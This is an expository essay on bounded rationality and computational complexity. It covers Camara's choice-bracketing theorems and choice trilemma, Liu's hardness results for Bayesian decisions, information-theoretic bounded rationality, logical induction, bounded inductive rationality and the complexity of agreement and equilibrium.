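Camara mainly studies agents who make many decisions at once. Suppose an investor has to choose between two options for each of 40 assets. There are only 80 options in total, but she can combine them in 2⁴⁰ ways, or about 1.1 trillion. She could avoid comparing all these combinations by considering each asset on its own, which economists call narrow choice bracketing.

Bracketing, or making each choice separately, can leave an agent worse off. In one of Camara's examples, a shopper can eat only one piece of fruit before the rest spoils, and she doesn't mind which kind. She chooses whether to get an apple if a coin lands heads or if it lands tails, and she faces the same choice for a pear, with the same coin flip. If she picks heads for one and tails for the other, she is sure to get fruit. But if she considers each fruit separately, heads and tails look equally good,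 so she may pick heads for both and go without fruit half the time.

Bracketing does no harm if the agent's utility function is additively separable, meaning that it is a sum with one term for each decision:

u(x) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + … + uₙ(xₙ).

The investor can then find the best combination by comparing the two options for each asset, which takes 80 evaluations instead of a trillion.

Camara's first theorem concerns symmetric agents, who don't care if the results of any two of their decisions are swapped. Symmetry is plausible for an investor, who doesn't care which asset a dollar comes from, but not for a shopper choosing between bread and shoes. If P ≠ NP, meaning that NP-hard problems have no tractable solution, then a symmetric agent can be both rational and tractable only if its utility function is additively separable. Such an agent makes the same choices as one who brackets narrowly,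 considering each decision separately.

If an investor cares only about her total income, her utility function is additively separable only if it is linear in income, which makes her risk neutral. She would be indifferent between a sure $50 and an even chance of $100. Economists usually assume that investors are risk averse and maximise expected utility. The theorem implies that, if P ≠ NP, no investor can do both on every menu of this kind in polynomial time.

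### Why other utility functions are intractable

Camara proves the theorem by showing that an agent who could quickly maximise any other symmetric utility function could also solve an NP-hard problem. Suppose a party host has many choices to make, such as red or white wine, meat or fish, and indoors or outdoors. Each guest has wishes about two of these choices and is happy if at least one comes true. One guest wants red wine or fish, and another wants white wine or a table outdoors. Pleasing as many guests as possible is an NP-hard problem called MAX 2-SAT.

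We can turn the host's problem into a menu for the shopper who can eat only one piece of fruit. After she chooses, someone draws a guest at random, and each option she chose, such as "red wine", yields a piece of fruit if it is one of that guest's wishes. Her utility is 1 if at least one of her choices matches a wish and 0 otherwise, so her expected utility is the share of guests her choices would make happy. If she could always maximise it quickly, the host could solve his problem quickly by copying her choices.

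Other utility functions need more elaborate lotteries, but all that matters is whether two things are worth more or less together than apart. Take the square root of total income. An investor who gets $1 from each of two assets on one occasion and nothing on another has a total utility of √2, or about 1.41. If she gets $1 from just one of the assets on both occasions, her total is 2. Camara shows that any such difference, in either direction, is enough to encode an NP-hard problem. (The theorem of the second best depends on interactions of a similar kind.)

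People do bracket their choices. Camara cites a 2009 study by Matthew Rabin and Georg Weizsäcker in which many participants bracketed so narrowly that they chose combinations of gambles plainly worse than others on offer. This fits the theorem but does not confirm it, because people may bracket for other reasons. Some economists attribute bracketing to limited attention, and others to people's efforts to stick to a goal.

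### Decisions that depend on a few others

Without symmetry, a tractable agent can take some interactions into account. Suppose someone must choose which of five cities to live in and whether to buy each of 40 products. Snow boots are worth more to her in Chicago than in Los Angeles, but once she has settled on a city, the boots do not affect the value of a hammock. There are about 5.5 trillion combinations of city and products, but she does not need to compare them all. She can decide on each product separately for each city, which takes 5 × 40 × 2 = 400 evaluations, and then compare the five resulting plans.

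Camara calls this dynamic choice bracketing. The agent goes through its decisions in some order and works out the best choice for each as a function of a few decisions it has not yet made. This is quick as long as it never has to consider too many decisions together.

To identify which utility functions allow this, Camara draws a point for each decision and joins two points if the utility function does not separate them. The Hadwiger number is the largest number of points, all joined to one another, that can be left after deleting points and merging joined ones. In the city example it is 2, however many products there are, because the products are joined only to the city. If every decision interacts with every other, it equals the number of decisions.

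A utility function is Hadwiger separable if this number grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of decisions. For example, someone with 1,000 yes-or-no decisions might divide them into 100 groups of ten and consider interactions only within each group. She would then check 100 × 2¹⁰ = 102,400 combinations instead of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. With 2,000 decisions, the groups could be slightly larger, but not twice as large.

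Camara's second theorem is that every rational and tractable agent has a Hadwiger separable utility function. The third is a partial converse. If a utility function is Hadwiger separable and not too hard to calculate for a single outcome, an agent can maximise expected utility in polynomial time on menus where each decision leaves the options for the others unchanged. In both theorems the agent may also use advice it doesn't have to compute, which can depend on the length of the menu's description but not on the menu's contents. This advice could represent what evolution or preparation has supplied for problems of that size.

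### Ninety-eight assets

An agent's objective may not be separable. Suppose an investor wants to maximise the expected square root of her total income. If P ≠ NP, she cannot do this on every menu in polynomial time. She could still satisfy the expected utility axioms by maximising a separable function instead, but Camara's fourth theorem shows how badly this can turn out.

The proof uses a menu like this one. Someone will draw a ball from an urn of balls numbered 1 to 100. The investor has 98 assets, numbered 1 to 98, and must choose between two options for each. The joint option pays $1 if the ball is number 99 or 100, a 2% chance, so the joint options for all the assets pay together. The separate option pays $1 if the ball's number matches the asset's, a 1% chance, so no two separate options pay together.

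If she takes the joint option for every asset, she has a 2% chance of getting $98, and her expected utility is 0.02 × √98 = 0.198. If she takes the separate option every time, she has a 98% chance of getting exactly $1, and her expected utility is 0.98. But an agent whose utility function is additively separable and rises with income compares a 2% chance of $1 with a 1% chance of $1 each time, and takes the joint option all 98 times.

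She could instead use a greedy rule, going through the assets in order and taking whichever option adds more to the expected square root of her income so far, as if each asset were the last. For the first asset, the joint option adds 0.02 and the separate option 0.01, so she takes the joint one. For the second, another joint option would raise her income from $1 to $2 when ball 99 or 100 appears, which adds 0.02 × (√2 − 1) = 0.0083. The separate option adds 0.01, so she takes that, and does the same for every later asset. Her expected utility is 0.02 + 97 × 0.01 = 0.99.

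With k joint options, her expected utility is 0.02√k + 0.01(98 − k), which is highest when k is 1. The separable agent therefore gets only 20% of the best possible result. With 9,998 assets and 10,000 balls, it would get 2%.

Dynamic bracketing does not solve the problem. A Hadwiger separable function can allow some interactions, but n decisions always include a large group, of roughly n divided by a power of log n, that do not interact with one another. One can build the same kind of menu from that group.

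### The choice trilemma

Camara calls the general result a choice trilemma. For many objectives, no choice rule can at once be tractable, satisfy the expected utility axioms and guarantee some fixed share, however small, of the best payoff on every menu. A rule can have any two of these properties. Exact maximisation satisfies the axioms and gives the best payoff but is intractable. Bracketing is tractable and satisfies the axioms but guarantees no fixed share. The greedy rule is tractable and guarantees half the best payoff but violates the axioms.

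Camara proves this for objectives that treat all decisions alike, always increase with income and have diminishing returns. The value of getting $1 from each of n assets must also grow no faster than n raised to some power less than 1. The square root of total income qualifies, because $1 from each of n assets is then worth √n.

The greedy rule's guarantee follows from diminishing returns. Suppose the investor has made all her greedy choices and then also receives the income from the best possible choices, one asset at a time. Each addition is worth no more than it would have been when she was deciding about that asset, because she had less income then. The option she chose at that point added at least as much. So the additions together are worth no more than her own choices, and the best choices alone are worth at most twice as much as hers.

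A shopper who follows the greedy rule may get no more than half of what she could have had. Suppose she first chooses between an apple if a coin lands heads and an apple if it lands tails, and then between a pear if the same coin lands heads and nothing. Under the greedy rule, she has no reason to prefer tails for the apple. If she picks heads, the pear is useless to her because she would already have an apple, so she gets fruit only half the time. Picking tails and then the pear would have given her fruit every time.

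The results depend on conjectures of different strengths. Most of the conjectures concern 3-SAT, which is like the host's problem except that each guest has three wishes and the question is whether the host can please everyone.

| Result | Conjecture it needs |
|---|---|
| A rational, tractable and symmetric agent has an additively separable utility function | P ≠ NP: no polynomial-time method solves 3-SAT |
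| A rational and tractable agent has a Hadwiger separable utility function | Non-uniform exponential time hypothesis: even with a polynomial amount of advice, no method solves 3-SAT in less than exponential time |
| An agent can maximise a Hadwiger separable utility function in polynomial time, with advice | None |
| The trilemma | NP ⊄ P/poly: even with a polynomial amount of advice, no polynomial-time method solves 3-SAT |

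In a 2018 poll that Camara cites, 88% of theoretical computer scientists believed that P ≠ NP. The other two conjectures are stronger, since each implies P ≠ NP. Camara still lists the paper as a working paper, and the *Journal of Political Economy* has asked for a revised version.

### What a successful rule gives up

The greedy rule treats each asset as infinitely more important than the next, which violates the continuity condition. Such preferences can still satisfy ordering and independence, so it may seem that a bounded agent only has to give up continuity.

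But other good rules violate other conditions. For the shopper who can eat only one piece of fruit, Camara describes a partly random rule that guarantees about 63% of the best payoff. A shopper who follows it may choose differently from the same menu on different days, so no fixed ranking describes her choices.

An agent with a tractable rule that satisfies the axioms can also combine it with the greedy rule by computing both choices for each menu and taking the better one. The combined rule is still tractable. It never does worse than the original and does far better on some menus, but it can rank two options one way on one menu and the opposite way on another. This also answers a possible objection to the trilemma, that a guaranteed share of the best payoff may be the wrong measure of success. Any sensible measure should favour a rule that is never worse and sometimes much better.

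This is stronger evidence against the imitation assumption than Cotton-Barratt's tax example. The tax-setter could not tell where to put the zero rate, whereas Camara's investor can imitate one of the ideal agent's best-known properties by making her choices satisfy the expected utility axioms. The ideal agent satisfies them because it maximises what it cares about, but she can do so only by maximising something else, and on some menus she then forgoes nearly everything she could have gained.

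### Uncertainty about the result of a calculation

*Uncertainty and computational complexity* (Bossaerts, Yadav and Murawski, 2019) makes a related case against Savage's theory of rational choice. In that theory, an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms acts as if it assigned a probability to every possible state of the world and maximised expected utility. One axiom requires the agent to rank all the acts it could perform. Someone who can buy any combination of ten goods already has 1,024 combinations to rank, and a typical American supermarket stocks more than 40,000 products.

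Bossaerts and colleagues argue that if someone's choices always match the solutions to an intractable problem, then she has solved it, by whatever means. They are answering economists, who often say that the theory doesn't describe anyone's thinking and only requires people to choose as if they had done the calculations. Camara responds similarly to the objection that people are not Turing machines, arguing that if someone could reliably make choices that the theorems classify as intractable, we could use her to solve problems that computer scientists have failed to solve for decades.

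Bossaerts and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with a backpack that can hold a weight of 265 and ten items, each with a value and a weight. Packing the items in order of value per unit of weight gives a total value of 322. The best selection is worth 375 and consists of three items that weigh 97, 116 and 52, which exactly fill the pack. Finding the best selection is NP-hard in general.

Bossaerts and colleagues then imagine ten securities, one for each item, that pay $1 if the item belongs to the best selection. These resemble ordinary securities, except that their payoffs don't depend on chance. The list of values and weights already determines which ones will pay, just as the definition of pi determines Savage's remote digit. If an investor gets 30 independent signals about an ordinary security, each right 70% of the time, she can go with the majority and be right about 99% of the time.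 For the backpack securities, an agent could start with a credence of one half that each item belongs to the best selection, try random selections and revise its credences after each one. They argue that such an agent may be perfectly coherent and still learn much more slowly than one that uses a good search method.

They also describe an experiment in which people had five minutes to solve problems of this kind with 10 to 12 items. The researchers measured a problem's difficulty by the number of items a person must choose correctly before filling the rest of the pack by value per unit of weight gives the best selection. That number is three in the example above. About 77% of participants found the best selection when the number was zero, but only about 7% did when it was four, even though people put more effort into the harder problems.

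The experiment shows that people do worse as the amount of computation increases, but not that NP-hardness is the reason. NP-hardness concerns how the work grows as problems get larger, and people have trouble even with ten items, when a computer can check every selection almost instantly.

### Can an agent update its credences quickly?

Conditionalization can be intractable too, even when the agent has only one simple decision to make. An agent with credences in 50 propositions can use a Bayesian network instead of a table of 2⁵⁰ numbers if each proposition depends directly on only a few others. The network stores those connections and a small table for each proposition. If each depends on at most three others, 50 × 8 = 400 numbers are enough.

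A Bayesian network saves memory but may not save computing time. *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (Liu, 2026) credits Gregory Cooper with showing in 1990 that such networks can encode NP-hard problems. Paul Dagum and Michael Luby showed in 1993 that accepting approximate answers does not always help.

The version of the party host's problem in which each guest has three wishes shows why. Suppose the host settles every question by tossing a coin. A network can represent this with a proposition for each coin, one for each guest's happiness, and a chain of propositions, each stating that all the guests so far are happy. Each proposition depends on at most three others. The probability of the last one, that everyone is happy, is above zero exactly when some set of choices would please all the guests. An agent that can calculate this probability can therefore solve an NP-hard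 problem. So can an agent that only estimates it to within a factor of two, because such an estimate must be zero when the probability is zero and positive when it isn't.

Liu's preprint, dated 31 August 2026, concerns an agent with a small, fixed decision problem. The agent knows how its evidence was produced, but nobody has told it how likely each possible piece of evidence is. For example, a regulator may understand the procedure behind a drug's safety report without knowing how likely the procedure is to give a particular result.

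Suppose an agent deciding whether to approve a drug thinks it is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and she gets 2 points for a correct decision and 1 for a wrong one. An unsafe drug produces a red report half the time. A safe drug produces one if a set of random inputs passes a complicated logical test. If the report is red, she should approve the drug when more than half of all possible inputs would pass the test, and reject it when fewer than half would. But deciding whether most inputs pass such a test is at least as hard as any problem in NP. Liu proves that an agent can always make the best choice in polynomial time only if one act is best in every state, so that the agent can ignore the evidence. The proof needs only two possible reports, so the difficulty does not come from the number of kinds of evidence.

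Settling for less than the best choice helps surprisingly little. The table applies Liu's theorems to the regulator.

| What the regulator wants to guarantee | What she can guarantee without reading the report | Conjecture under which she cannot quickly guarantee more |
|---|---|---|
| A share of the best payoff after every report | 50%, by always making the same decision | P ≠ NP |
| The same share on average over her own coin tosses | 75%, by tossing a fair coin | RP ≠ NP |
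| A share of the best average payoff over all reports | 75%, by always making the same decision | BPP ≠ SZK |

RP ≠ NP means quick methods that use random numbers cannot solve every problem in NP either. BPP ≠ SZK implies there is no quick way to tell whether two random processes produce nearly identical results or almost completely different ones. BPP ≠ SZK is a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, but several encryption systems depend on problems in SZK being hard.

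The regulator can do better if there are few possible reports and she accepts a small risk of failure. She simulates the procedure many times each for a safe drug and an unsafe one, counts how often each report appears, and treats these frequencies as the true probabilities. Each simulation is easy because she only has to run a known procedure forward, whereas the samples in Vul and colleagues' model may be hard to draw. By Liu's formula, if there are two possible reports, 1,189 simulations of each kind of drug give her a 99% chance of finding a policy that earns at least 90% of the best average payoff.

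This does not conflict with the hardness results, because simulation does not guarantee a good decision after every report. When a report is almost equally likely for safe and unsafe drugs, she may misjudge which is more likely, but the mistake then makes her decisions only slightly worse on average. She may also handle a very rare report badly because it never appeared in her simulations, but she will seldom see such a report. With 2⁴⁰ possible reports, the same formula gives about 135 trillion simulations of each kind of drug. Liu also proves that, in the worst case, methods of this kind cannot manage with many fewer.

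### Are the hard cases common?

Most of these hardness results concern guarantees that must hold for every menu or every way of producing evidence. A critic may object that we learn little from a few contrived cases about the choices people usually face, and the example of the 98 assets is contrived. If every option paid independently of the others, an investor who took the 2% option each time would be making the best possible choice.

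In *Tractable Choice*, a later summary, Camara answers critics of worst-case analysis with the example of an algorithm that takes a minute on 99% of problems and a year on the rest. A sensible person would stop it after a minute and, if it had not finished, pick something reasonable. This method is tractable, but it does not maximise expected utility, because the standard definition requires the best choice every time. Camara concludes that the critics should ask for a more flexible definition of rationality, not a different definition of tractability.

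This is a good defence of the claim that a sensible bounded agent may violate the axioms, but a weaker defence of the claim that satisfying them leaves an agent much worse off. The loss depends on how often the agent meets menus like the one with 98 assets, which Camara's theorems do not establish. Camara allows that maximising expected utility may be tractable on a restricted set of menus. Liu likewise expects many particular ways of producing evidence to be easy to interpret, and suggests studying how often hard ones arise in practice.

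### Can observed choices reveal the limit?

In *A Revealed Preference Approach to Computational Complexity in Economics*, Echenique, Golovin and Wierman (2010) reached what looks like the opposite conclusion. They studied shoppers who choose goods within a budget, a problem that is computationally hard in the worst case. They proved that if a record of what a shopper bought at various prices is consistent with her maximising some utility function, it is also consistent with her maximising one that is easy to maximise. Requiring the function to be easy to maximise therefore places no additional restriction on such data.

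The two results are compatible. Echenique and colleagues consider a finite record of purchases without risk and may choose any utility function that fits it. Camara considers choices among lotteries and requires one rule to work on every menu, including menus larger than any yet seen.

No finite record of decisions could refute Camara's second theorem either. Even if a record covers 50 decisions and all of them interact, any further decisions might not. The agent's utility function would then be Hadwiger separable, because its Hadwiger number would never rise above 50. The theorem restricts how an agent's preferences extend to ever larger menus, and nobody can observe this directly.

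A few observed choices are more informative when an agent's preferences are symmetric. Suppose an investor treats all assets alike, and her choices between simple lotteries show that she is averse to risk in her total income. If P ≠ NP and she has only polynomial time to choose, she must fail to maximise expected utility on some menus, although these may be rare or very large.

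## Which rational properties appear as computing power grows?

Camara fixed a limit on computation and worked out what a rational agent must give up under it. Cotton-Barratt proposed loosening the limit gradually and recording which properties of the ideal agent appear. A bounded agent can reasonably aim for a property that even agents with modest computing power can have, but aiming for one that appears only with unlimited computation, or that no machine can have, may be a waste of effort.

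### From habit to the best choice

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a family of agents that differ in a single number, b, which sets how cheap computation is. Each agent starts with a default, which is a probability Q(x) of choosing each option x before it has thought about the matter. Thinking changes these into new probabilities P(x), and the agent's choice probabilities are those that maximise

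Σ P(x)·U(x) − (1/b) Σ P(x)·ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The first sum is expected utility. The second measures how far the agent has moved from its default. The penalty for moving is large when b is small.

The logarithm comes from a model of thinking as random search. If a share p of the options is good enough, an agent that draws options at random needs 1/p draws on average to find one. Ortega and colleagues assume that the penalty for searching rises continuously as p falls, and that penalties add up over stages, so that narrowing the options to a half and then to half of that carries the same penalty as narrowing them directly to a quarter. Only a multiple of −ln p meets both conditions. Going from one draw to two therefore adds as much penalty as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If every draw instead adds the same penalty, as in the earlier example where each sample takes one second, the total is proportional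 to the number of draws.

The best probabilities are

P(x) = Q(x)·e^(b·U(x)) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes them add up to 1. Suppose two options have utilities of 1 and 0.9 and the default is even. The agent chooses the better one with probability 0.525 when b is 1, 0.731 when b is 10 and 0.99995 when b is 100. At b = 0 it follows its default, and as b grows without limit it becomes certain to choose the best option.

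The agent doesn't have to calculate any of this. It can draw an option from its default and accept it with probability e^(b(U(x) − U*)), where U* is the highest utility available. If it rejects the option, it draws again. Ortega and colleagues simulated this with a million options whose utilities were the squares of evenly spaced numbers between 0 and 1. Their formulas give the following averages for such a case.

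| b | Options inspected | Utility of the choice |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 1.9 | 0.43 |
| 10 | 19 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 199 | 0.99 |

With b at 100, the agent inspects about one option in 5,000 and gets 99% of the best possible utility. The figures would be the same for ten million options with the same spread of utilities. An agent that insists on the best option has to inspect all of them. In this model, an agent therefore gets most of the value of an ideal choice with little computing power.

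The family also seems to avoid the regress of deciding how to decide. Ortega and colleagues suppose that the agent aims for the highest utility and runs out of resources at a moment it cannot foresee. The agent does not weigh utility against the resources that thinking uses, so the result looks like a deliberate trade-off only to an observer.

### What fails at every finite b

At any finite b, some features of expected utility theory are missing. The agent never becomes certain to choose the best option, because every option in its default keeps some probability. The closer two options are in utility, the larger b must be for the agent to choose the better one reliably. To do so 99% of the time from an even default, it needs b to be about 46 if their utilities differ by 0.1, and about 4,600 if they differ by 0.001. But mistakes between close options lose little utility, and the expected loss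 from such a choice is never more than about 0.28/b, whatever the difference.

Habits also continue to influence the agent's choices, whereas they make no difference to an ideal agent's. If the agent's default is to take the worse option 90% of the time, it still does so 77% of the time at b = 10, compared with 27% if its default were to take each option half the time.

An ideal agent's choice also doesn't depend on how many times an option appears on a list. If the worse option appears twice and the default gives all three entries equal probability, the probability of choosing the better option at b = 10 falls from 0.731 to 0.576. Splitting a single option's default probability between the two copies removes the problem, but the agent has to recognise them as copies first.

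Finally, a maximiser of expected utility never needs to choose at random, since some single option is always at least as good as any mixture. For the agents in this family, though, a mixture is strictly better than any single option at every finite b, because the last step towards certainty loses more than it gains.

The model loosens only one kind of limit. Ortega and colleagues assume that a single number can represent every constraint on an agent's thinking, and in their search example the agent can evaluate any option in a fixed number of steps. Savage's bettor has only ten options, but evaluating even one is hard because it requires computing a remote digit of pi.

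### Credences about unfinished calculations

An agent that has not finished a calculation still needs credences about its result, but coherence does not allow it to be uncertain about that result. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) proposes a weaker standard that a computer can meet.

"Logical Induction" treats credences as prices. Each mathematical claim has a share that pays $1 if the claim is true, and a reasoner with a credence of 0.3 in the claim must buy or sell the share at 30 cents. Every day, a slow search for proofs adds to the list of known theorems, and traders place orders. Each trader is a program whose running time on day n is at most polynomial in n, so traders can run for longer as the days pass.

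A trader exploits the reasoner if the trader's possible losses stay limited while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the reasoner always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5, and it gains 50 cents a day from then on. A trader can also profit from claims that nobody will ever settle. Suppose A and B are two such claims, priced at 20 and 30 cents. Ten shares of each cost $5, and once somebody proves that at least one of the two claims is true, the shares are worth at least $10 together.

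Garrabrant and colleagues define a logical inductor as a reasoner that no trader using a reasonably fast program can exploit. This requirement is weaker than that of the usual Dutch book argument, which forbids every set of bets that guarantees a loss, including bets that only someone who knew a remote digit of pi could place.

Garrabrant and colleagues proved that an algorithm can meet this standard. On day n, it pools the first n traders, limits how much each can lose, and searches for prices at which the pool gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars however the open questions turn out. These gains total less than $1 over all days. If any single trader could exploit the reasoner, the pool could too, so none can. They do not give a definite running time, because it depends on details such as the order in which the algorithm lists the traders. They call the algorithm theoretically interesting but impractical.

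### Patterns first, coherence last

A logical inductor learns any pattern that a fast program can detect, since a trader could otherwise make money from it. Suppose a program always outputs 0, 1 or 2, but its running time grows rapidly with its input. Suppose also that the only way to prove it will output one of these numbers for a given input is to run it. From some day on, a logical inductor is nearly certain by day n that the program will output 0, 1 or 2 on input n, even if that run won't finish for centuries. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this with the mathematician G. H. Hardy learning to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved formulas after verifying enough of them.

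A logical inductor learns how often each outcome occurs when no fast program can find a pattern in the outcomes. If remote digits of pi are as hard to predict as they seem, its credence that such a digit is a 7 approaches 10%. This is the credence Savage's bettor needed to value a blind guess at €1.

A logical inductor becomes fully coherent only in the limit. Each of its credences eventually settles, because a trader could profit from a price that kept swinging between 40 and 60 cents by buying low and selling high. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that these limiting credences are coherent. Before then, the inductor is only roughly coherent, and only for some claims. For example, it can learn that its credences in "this program outputs 0" and "this program outputs 1" should total at most 1, long before it can run the program.

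Other ideal properties never appear. A perfect reasoner would presumably approach certainty about a true generalisation as it checked more and more cases. One example, if it is true, is "every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes". No algorithm, however much computing power it has, can do this for all such generalisations and also be coherent in the limit.

We also cannot calculate in advance how long a logical inductor will take to become confident of each theorem. Suppose a program could compute the day after which the credence in a given claim would stay above any chosen level short of certainty, if the claim were a theorem. We could then determine whether any given claim is a theorem by searching for a proof while also watching for a day when the credence was lower than the program allows for a theorem. One of the two searches would always succeed, because a logical inductor's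 credence in an unprovable claim settles below 1. But no program can decide which claims are theorems of a theory rich enough to describe computer programs, so the supposed program cannot exist.

### Learning to choose

A logical inductor does not choose what to think about or how to act. In *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) developed a related theory for agents that face a series of decisions and receive a reward between 0 and 1 after each one.

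Their agent picks an option in each round and estimates its reward. It also has a list of hypotheses, programs that recommend an option and promise a reward. To count as rational, the agent must meet two requirements. First, its estimates must not be higher on average than its rewards in the long run. Second, if a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent must keep testing it by following its advice. The agent may go on rejecting the hypothesis only if the rewards in these tests fall short of the promises by a total that grows without limit.

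Suppose that in each round the agent can take a sure amount x, which varies, or bet that a remote binary digit of pi is 1. The bet pays 1 if the digit is 1 and nothing otherwise. A hypothesis that recommends the sure amount and promises x is always right, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least x. Another hypothesis recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, the bet pays 0.5 on average, which is more than promised, so the agent's estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same holds for any promise below 0.5. The agent must therefore estimate at least x or 0.5, whichever is higher, and because it may not overestimate, it must also earn that much on average. To do so, it must bet when x is below 0.5 and take the sure amount when x is above 0.5, in all but a vanishing share of rounds.

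Oesterheld and colleagues proved that, in the long run, agents of this kind earn on average at least as much as any option whose minimum payoff they can work out efficiently, so they learn to avoid repeated sure losses. They also learn to earn at least the average payoff of an option whose results they cannot predict.

An agent can meet the theory's standard with little more computation than its hypotheses use. If each hypothesis takes on the order of g(t) steps in round t, the agent can do so in about g(t)·q(t) steps, where q may be any easily computed function that grows to infinity, however slowly. For example, q could be ln(ln t), which is still below 6 in round 10⁸⁰.

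The agent always needs some extra speed over its hypotheses. If it were only as fast as they are, a hypothesis could predict what the agent was about to do, recommend something else and promise the highest possible reward. The agent would never follow this recommendation, so it would have no tests to justify rejecting the hypothesis. A faster agent can consider hypotheses that were too slow for its predecessor, but no amount of computing power lets it properly test every hypothesis as fast as itself.

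In another example, an ideal agent cannot exist. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's own program chooses the first option on this problem, and 0 otherwise. An ideal agent would know everything, including its own choice, and would always choose the better option. That is impossible here, because whichever option it chooses, the other is worth more. The bounded agent learns to take the 0.5 in all but a vanishing share of rounds, because the first option always pays 0.5 and the second pays nothing when chosen.

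### Agreeing with another agent

Some ideal properties involve more than one agent. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two honest Bayesians with the same prior credences cannot agree to disagree. If each knows the other's current opinion, knows that the other knows this, and so on, their opinions must be the same.

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson worked out how much talking and calculating the two need to agree. With high probability, they can bring their estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1 to within ε of each other by exchanging on the order of 1/ε² bits, however much each of them knows. For a difference of 0.1, that is on the order of 100 bits, which is a short conversation.

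Aaronson also describes a way for agents with limited computing power to imitate perfect Bayesians in such a conversation, so that nobody who examined their knowledge and the transcript could tell the difference. The time this takes grows exponentially with 1/ε⁶, though not with the amount the agents know. At ε = 0.1, 1/ε⁶ is a million, and 2 to the power of a million has more than 300,000 digits, so nobody could run the procedure at that level of accuracy.

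### Equilibrium in games

Economists often assume that rational players will be in a Nash equilibrium, where each player's strategy is a best response to the others' strategies. A correlated equilibrium is looser. Players may respond to a shared signal, and none of them gains by ignoring it. Suppose two drivers meet at a junction. A driver who goes while the other waits gets 1, and a driver who waits gets 0. If both go, they crash and get −10 each. A traffic light that shows green to one driver at random and red to the other creates a correlated equilibrium, in which each driver gets 0.5 on average. Without a signal, the only Nash equilibrium that treats the drivers alike is for each to go with probability 1/11. Each then gets 0 on average, and they crash about once in 121 meetings.

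Correlated equilibrium is also much easier to reach. Linear programming can find one in time polynomial in the size of the payoff table. Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra showed that players' pattern of play can also approach the set of correlated equilibria without the players looking for one. This happens if they keep forecasting what their opponents will do, respond as well as they can to those forecasts, and are calibrated, so that what they forecast with 30% probability happens 30% of the time.

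Growing computing power is less likely to bring agents to a Nash equilibrium. John Nash proved that every finite game has one, but in 2006 Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that finding one is as hard as any problem in the class PPAD, and nobody knows a polynomial-time method for the hardest problems in that class. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng extended this result to two-player games. Like NP-hardness, it concerns the worst case, and equilibria are easy to find in many games.

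The agents in Oesterheld and colleagues' theory need not end up in either kind of equilibrium. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player gets 0.6 if both cooperate and 0.2 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 1 and the other player gets nothing. Two of these agents can learn to cooperate almost always. For example, if they happen to test defection in the same rounds, each finds that defecting gives 0.2 and cooperating gives 0.6. They can also learn to defect. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that almost any pattern of play can emerge if it gives each player more than the player could have secured alone, which is 0.2 here. Even unlimited time to learn does not determine which pattern emerges. The researchers leave open whether some of these agents' habits of play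 converge to an equilibrium.

### Standards that a bounded agent can meet in full

Abram Demski, who developed the theory with two others, has argued that theorists should look for more standards of this kind. Some people read the axioms of rational choice as rules to follow. Others read them as a description of a perfect machine, like the Carnot engine in physics, which nobody can build but which sets an upper limit on how efficient real engines can be. Demski finds the second reading useful but wants standards that agents with limited resources can fully satisfy.

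One of Demski's reasons is that an agent cannot try to minimise its distance from ideal behaviour if it cannot compute that behaviour. He also shares Cotton-Barratt's worry about copying one part of an ideal policy without the rest. The axioms also reveal inconsistencies without showing how to repair them. Suppose someone values a prospect at 4.2, then splits it into two separate cases and finds that they contribute 1.1 and 3.4, or 4.5 in total. Most people would trust the more detailed figures, and Demski would like a theory that explains when they are right to do so.

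He points out that computer scientists already use "optimal" the way he recommends, since an optimal sorting algorithm is one that somebody can run. He also thinks that a good account of approximation can make the original ideal less important. Logical induction grew out of attempts to approximate an ideal set of credences about logic, but most of its results concern how credences behave as they approach the limit. Likewise, he doubts that we should call an equilibrium the rational outcome if no bounded players could learn to reach it.

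Demski gives a counterexample to his own suggestion. Some theorems show that an agent who accepts every change that is better in some respect and worse in none will end up acting as if it had probabilities and maximised expected utility. Probabilities are still useful to such an agent, because real choices usually involve trade-offs, where no option is better in every respect. The agent can't settle these just by looking for improvements of that kind, and probabilities help it weigh them.

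Oesterheld and colleagues note that bounded-optimal programs are usually hard to find, whereas their own kind of agent can be constructed for a very wide range of problems. However, these agents are guaranteed to behave sensibly only in the limit.

### How much is a guarantee in the limit worth?

Agents run for a finite time, and a guarantee about the limit is compatible with any behaviour over a finite period. If someone replaced a logical inductor's first million days of credences with nonsense, it would still be a logical inductor. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) makes the related criticism that the theory provides no effective estimates of how much computation a reasoner needs for a particular task.

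Properties that hold only in the limit leave much open, as the auction that Oesterheld and colleagues use to build their agent shows. In each round, the hypotheses bid for the right to decide. A hypothesis cannot bid more than it owns, and the winner pays its bid and keeps the reward. Every hypothesis also receives an allowance, so that it can try again from time to time. The allowances must shrink over time, because their total caps how much the agent can overestimate its rewards. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, for example, giving hypothesis i an allowance of 1/(n·i²) in round n.

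Suppose the first hypothesis reliably earns 0.5 and bids that much every round, the tenth would earn 0.9 if it won, and no other hypothesis does better than the first. The tenth has to save up 0.5 before it can win. On this schedule, that takes about 3 × 10²¹ rounds. With an allowance of 1/(√n·i²), which also meets the conditions of the proof, it takes about 660. Both agents fully satisfy the theory's standard, but only the second is useful. The larger allowance also loosens the limit on overestimation, which rises from about 0.01 to about 0.10 a round on average over the first 1,000 rounds.

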